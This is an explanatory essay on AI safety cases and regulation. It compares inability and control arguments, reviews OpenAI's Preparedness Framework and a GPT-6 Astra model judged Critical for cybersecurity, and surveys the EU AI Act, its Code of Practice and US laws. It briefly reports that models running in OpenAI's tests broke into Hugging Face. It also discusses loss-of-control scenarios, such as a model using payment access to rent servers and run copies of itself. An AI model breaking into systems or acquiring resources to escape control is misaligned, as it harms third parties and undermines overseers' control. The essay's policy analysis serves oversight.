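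"Lack of autonomous capability" is an odd safeguard because there is nothing to implement, and OpenAI lists the possible measures for it as "Not applicable". It is still useful if a model crosses the High threshold because it can help an expert with an attack, but cannot carry out a long attack alone. OpenAI could then cite that inability when arguing that misalignment risk is low, and rely on restrictions to address misuse.

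The same ground for confidence has a different label in each scheme.

| Why the harm should not happen | Clymer and colleagues | Balesni and colleagues | Lee and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the skill | Inability | Scheming inability or harm inability | Intrinsic | Below the threshold, or lack of autonomous capability |
| The model lacks a channel | Control | Harm control, or harm inability in one setting | Control-based | System architecture |
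| Somebody supervises its actions | Control | Harm control | Mostly control-based | Usage monitoring or system oversight |
| Training makes it refuse | Trustworthiness | Alignment, as support | Intrinsic | Robustness or alignment |

OpenAI says it has abandoned the "flawed approach" of judging safeguards by repeating capability tests on the safeguarded model. A model that refuses gets a low score on such a test, but the score doesn't show how much effort it would take to overcome the refusals. OpenAI now plans to assess each safeguard directly.

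A new model can trigger a new assessment, and so can a significant change to how an existing model is deployed. OpenAI's examples of such changes are allowing fine-tuning, publishing the weights and adding significant features. A change triggers an assessment if it makes earlier reports no longer reasonably applicable and could plausibly create a risk they don't address. A powerful new connector could therefore require an assessment even if the model's scores stayed the same, but changes that customers make are less likely to trigger one.

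OpenAI says much more about when it needs safeguards than about how well they have to work. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and leaves the judgment to its Safety Advisory Group and leadership. Leadership makes the final decision and can act without the group. OpenAI can also relax its requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous system without similar safeguards. To do so, it must say so publicly, keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

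### Other developers

Capability thresholds are common in the industry. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published policies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and notes that every policy in its first comparison, in August 2024, used such thresholds.

Anthropic's CB-2 threshold for new weapons concerns a model's competence. Its threshold for AI research concerns the pace of the company's work, which depends on how staff use the model as well as on its competence. Anthropic considers access separately, in risk reports that cover what a model could do inside the company and elsewhere.

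Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, by Phuong and colleagues, argues from inability. The company has also used *classifiers*, programs that detect dangerous requests or answers. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* criticizes the company's report on one model for giving almost no information about its safeguards, including how robust they were. The same piece doubts xAI's claim that its model refused almost all harmful requests even without filters, because the model answered direct questions about making a nerve agent. It adds that xAI may have meant its safeguards to be narrow. In both cases, outsiders know that the company relies on something besides inability but have little evidence about how well it works.

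Tse and colleagues' framework for open models instead includes circumstances, such as society's defences, in the threshold itself. A single combined verdict can hide which part of the judgment determined the result. OpenAI's two reports make it easier to see whether a model passed because it was weak or because somebody restricted it.

### GPT-6 Astra

In April 2025, OpenAI made an inability claim in its Preparedness Framework. It wrote that its most advanced models had so far been safe to deploy in the areas it tracked, such as biology and cybersecurity, because they weren't capable enough to pose severe risks there even without safeguards. It also warned that it would soon need safeguards it could rely on.

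Sixteen months later, the claim no longer held for cybersecurity. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the Critical level, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company had paused deployment-focused training for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and stopped many other Astra and cyber-related projects until they could meet a stricter security standard.

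The 2025 version of the framework required OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but was still rewriting it in August. The pauses resembled the required halt, but they covered particular training runs and projects, and at that stage OpenAI had said only that Astra might be Critical.

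In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements, but it kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that in July OpenAI dissolved the preparedness team, which was responsible for the Preparedness Framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* suggests that the main test of the rewrite will be whether it makes the emergency safeguards permanent.

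On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would have access to the model's full cyber capabilities. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, the company began releasing the model to selected organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, according to OpenAI's release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

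OpenAI had thus replaced a claim about what its model could do with claims about who could get the model to do it. For the testers, it relies on trust-based access, one of the safeguards against malicious users in its 2025 framework. For everyone else, it relies on the model's refusals and any other safeguards that keep the public from using Astra's full abilities. Capability tests can show how strong these protections need to be, but not whether they work. That requires evidence about how OpenAI chooses its testers, whether anyone else can use their accounts, how well the refusals withstand attack and how well OpenAI protects the weights.

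The declaration also makes it hard for OpenAI to claim that Astra lacks the autonomy to attack a computer system by itself. A model can meet OpenAI's definition of Critical in cybersecurity by working without human intervention, or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal. To address the risk of an attack by a misaligned Astra, OpenAI therefore has to rely on the model's alignment, on oversight or on a system that denies the model what it would need.

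Vetting customers does little about that risk. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July were running in OpenAI's own tests, with no customer involved. Some measures that OpenAI announced in August address the risk more directly, such as stronger monitoring throughout development and earlier alignment and security safeguards.

OpenAI also plans to give more people access to Astra and introduce less restrictive cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. Astra's capability scores could stay the same throughout that expansion. If OpenAI keeps the trigger from its 2025 framework, it should reassess the safeguards before any expansion large enough to make its existing Safeguards Report out of date.

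## How do laws and regulators treat the two claims?

OpenAI wrote the framework that determines when it must reassess Astra, and can change that framework. Companies have less freedom when a law sets the terms. Some rules apply to a model because of what it can do, and others apply to a product because of how people will use it. The rules also differ on whether a company must repeat its assessment when only the model's access has changed.

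Suppose a provider doesn't change a model's parameters but gives it a web browser and a way to pay for things. The model will score the same on every old test, but it can now rent servers, order laboratory supplies and open paid accounts.

### Capability and purpose in the EU AI Act

The AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the law as it stood in July 2026, a model belongs in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Giving a model a browser and a payment card involves no training, so it can't push the model over that threshold.

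The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Here the law does consider access. *Recital 111* lists "the tools it has access to" among the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, along with the model's autonomy and number of users. In its answers to questions about AI agents, the Commission says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive, though it calls its views on agents preliminary. Access to a browser could therefore lead the Commission to designate a model that took less computing power to train.

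However, someone would first have to notice that the model has a browser. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the computing threshold. This rule gives a provider no reason to report a new tool if its model is below the threshold.

A provider above the threshold can argue that its model doesn't belong in the class because it lacks high-impact capabilities. This is a legal version of an inability claim, but it depends on how the model compares with other models, whereas a safety case addresses whether the model could cause a particular harm. A model can be less capable than the leading models and still be dangerous. GLM-5.3, for example, turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks. The Commission also lets providers argue that a model presents no systemic risk "for other reasons", but doesn't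 explain whether these could include a lack of tools.

A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a model's designation once six months have passed. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the request to give objective, detailed and new reasons. Removing the browser might be such a reason, since tools are among the criteria for designation. But the provider would presumably have to show that the browser had mattered to the original decision.

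To determine whether a system is *high-risk* under the Act, the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* starts from the purpose that the provider specifies, rather than from the system's competence or access. An office assistant that ranks job applicants is probably high-risk even if it can only display text, while one that buys the firm's stationery probably isn't, even though it can spend money.

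The legal definition of purpose includes the "specific context and conditions of use", as Freshfields notes, so a provider can narrow a system's purpose by describing a narrow deployment. But under the Commission's guidelines, the provider can't avoid the high-risk class merely by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service.

The European Commission says that changes to an AI system have no legal implications in principle, but that a substantial modification to a high-risk system may require a new conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. This rule might apply if an applicant-ranking system were given a browser that changed how it judged people, but it would not apply if the stationery buyer were given the same browser. Lawmakers have postponed the duties for uses such as recruitment to December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU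 Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### What the Code of Practice covers

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed European treatment of access. It explains how providers of models with systemic risk can meet their duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show that it complies in some other adequate way. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, but not Meta, DeepSeek or Z.AI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

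The chapter applies to models, not AI systems, but recital (b) says that providers should consider the system's architecture, the other software into which the model may be integrated, and the computing resources available when it runs, as far as they can reasonably foresee these.

The glossary also treats copies of a model with different tools as versions of the same model, so the provider in the browser example has created a new version but not a new model. The Commission treats a provider's later changes similarly. Clifford Chance (2025), a law firm, explains that developments after a model's main training run belong to the same model's lifecycle. The provider's duty to assess the model therefore continues.

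Samwald and colleagues divide the sources of systemic risk into capabilities, propensities, and a third group that contains affordances and other circumstances. This division is close to the one between competence, propensity and opportunity. They put "capabilities to use tools" in the first group and "access to tools" in the third. The third group also includes the level of human oversight, the number of users and how the provider releases the model, so a provider that follows the list would have to consider a clerk who stops checking the assistant's work.

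The Code is concerned only with large-scale harm. It names four risks that every signatory must examine:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, but even a convincing false invoice sent to one customer would not be one. Payment access matters under the Code because a model might use it to rent computers to run copies of itself, or to help a person obtain materials for a weapon.

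### What signatories must do and what they can choose

The Code often requires a procedure and lets the signatory decide how strict to make it.

| Subject | What the Code requires | What the signatory decides |
|---|---|---|
| Regular checks (Measure 1.2) | Lighter tests at set trigger points throughout the model's life | Whether to define those points by time, computing power, user access, affordances or something else |
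| Evaluations (Measure 3.2) | State-of-the-art tests, including open-ended ones | How far to test affordances as well as capabilities |
| Risk tiers (Measure 4.1) | Measurable tiers based on capabilities, at least one of which the model has not reached | Where to draw each line, and whether to include propensities or estimates of risk |
| Reasons for release (Measure 7.2) | A detailed justification, and the foreseeable conditions under which it would fail | Which conditions to list |
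| Updates (Measure 7.6) | A new assessment when something materially undermines the justification | Whether a change is material |

Measure 1.2 gives affordances and user access only as examples of possible triggers. A signatory could therefore define its trigger points only by time and training compute, run no extra test when it added the browser, and still follow the measure. It would have to describe and justify its choice of trigger points in the safety framework it gives to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

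Measure 3.2 calls for tests of a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". Although "and/or", read literally, would let a signatory test capabilities alone, the Code also directs signatories to interpret its measures in light of their purpose. A signatory whose argument rests on missing tools would have trouble explaining why it never tested that part of the argument.

The risk tiers are based mainly on competence. This makes sense for a threshold that has to stay meaningful as products change, but a model that is given a browser can become more dangerous while staying in the same tier. The Code therefore relies on the overall risk assessment and the rules about updates to detect changes in opportunity.

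### Tests that match the product

A developer that tests a model without tools and then sells it with them would break the Code's rules on elicitation. Appendix 3 requires signatories to test a model under conditions that match its expected use, for example by giving it equivalent tools and scaffolding. Expected use includes use in products that the signatory has planned or considered. It also includes known uses of similar models, unless the signatory can rule them out for its own model.

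Under the requirement covering similar models, if competitors' models already browse and make purchases, a provider may have to test its own model with a browser and payment access before it has decided to offer those features.

Signatories must also match the elicitation abilities of the attackers in their risk scenarios, so a provider worried about a skilled group can't rely on a few prompts from its own staff. The Code calls for enough engineering support to find software faults and refusals that could make the scores too low. Testers must also have adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests that 20 business days is long enough for most evaluations.

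The signatory's report to the AI Office must compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk from the fully elicited model. The comparison shows how much of the argument depends on the model being weak and how much depends on restrictions around it. The report must also explain the signatory's assumptions about how others will integrate the model.

These assumptions may be wrong, because providers know little about the tools their customers connect. The Code allows for this by requiring signatories to keep a description of how the model is integrated into AI systems only "insofar as the Signatory is aware of such information".

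### Does a browser require a new assessment?

Under Measure 7.6 of the Code, a signatory must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risk "has been materially undermined". Examples include material changes in the model's affordances, such as "access to additional tools", and in how people use the model or build it into systems. A change in access can therefore require an update even if the model's parameters stay the same.

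The signatory must then repeat the full assessment, though it can reuse parts that are still appropriate. If it is deliberately changing a model that it sells, it must finish both the assessment and the updated report before offering the change. The outcome in the browser example depends on what the provider argued earlier.

If the provider had argued that the model couldn't escape control because it had no means of buying computing power, giving the model payment access would remove a premise of that argument. The provider should already have listed payment access as a condition under which the justification would fail, and would need a new assessment before launch.

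If the provider had already tested the model with a browser and payment access and found the risk acceptable, the Code can support either view on whether an update is needed. The justification still seems to hold, so there may be nothing to update. But the Code gives a material change in affordances as an example of reasonable grounds for an update, which suggests that the provider should at least write one. Reusing the earlier tests would limit the work involved.

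The hardest case is a provider that had never considered payments. It has to decide whether the change is material, and the Code sets no measure for this, such as a spending limit or a number of users. A card with a €20 limit that works at one shop is very different from a card with a €20,000 limit that works anywhere. The provider also has a commercial reason to conclude that the change is minor.

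A separate rule may cover some of these changes later. Signatories must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed. This exemption doesn't include the word "materially", so a provider that had added even a modest tool would need another ground for skipping the update, such as the imminent release of a more capable model.

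If a customer adds the browser instead, the provider isn't making a deliberate change of its own and doesn't have to complete an assessment first. It has a "reasonable amount of time" to make an update after it becomes aware of grounds for one. Customers could be using the model with payment access for months before the provider learns of it. Recital (b) reduces the problem only if the provider foresaw such a product and assessed it in advance.

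Serious incidents and near misses can also require an update, even if they involve only a similar model, including one from another company. For example, if a competitor's model used its payment access to rent servers without permission, the provider might have to reconsider its own model, even though neither that model nor the provider's product had changed.

### Where equal scores are not enough

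The Code reduces some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one whose risks the provider has already found acceptable. For example, the provider doesn't need outside evaluators for it. To qualify, the new model must generally score no higher than the older one on the relevant benchmarks, and there must be no known difference in affordances or other characteristics that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk. A provider therefore couldn't rely on identical scores to show that the version with a browser is similarly safe to the version without one.

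The Code's rules on security are less careful. They exempt a model if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model whose parameters anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing a model worse than one available for free. But the Code doesn't specify whether the model has to be inferior at everything or only overall, and a model that is weaker overall could still be better at attacking computers. The exemption also makes more sense for misuse than for misalignment, because the existence of a better public model does nothing to prevent misalignment.

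### Enforcement

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission's powers to enforce them began only on 2 August 2026. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists requests for information, access to models and recalls among these powers, and the Commission can also impose fines. During the first year, the AI Office treated signatories that had not fully implemented the Code as acting in good faith. For models placed on the market before August 2025, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

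A regulator couldn't check a claim about opportunity with access to the model alone, so it might also have to question the provider's customers. Following the Code doesn't conclusively prove that a company has complied with the Act, so the Commission could still disagree with a provider that judged its browser immaterial. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

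### The United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework, as well as a report before or when they deploy a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one.

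SB 53 requires each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides whether a model has been substantially modified, but doesn't specify whether adding a browser and payment access qualifies. One developer could count any tool that lets a model spend money, while another could count only further training. Both could comply if they described their criteria and followed them. The count of training operations includes later fine-tuning, but adding a tool doesn't increase it.

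The law's thresholds concern capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, but its definition of that risk also involves opportunity. The definition includes cyberattacks and theft that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model needs both skill and access to carry out either. A developer could have good reason to revisit its risk assessment after giving a model access to payments, even if the developer's own criteria didn't require a new public report.

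New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Lawmakers brought the final version closer to California's law, so developers will probably face similar uncertainty about new tools in New York.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body, offers voluntary guidance. Its draft *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) advises developers to anticipate how people might misuse a model, and to measure and manage that risk before deployment. A provider following that advice would consider what a criminal could do with the browser and the payment card. But the draft is about deliberate misuse, so it is less useful for a model that spends money on its own initiative. In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) asked the public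 for information on securing AI agents, including ways to constrain and monitor what they can access.
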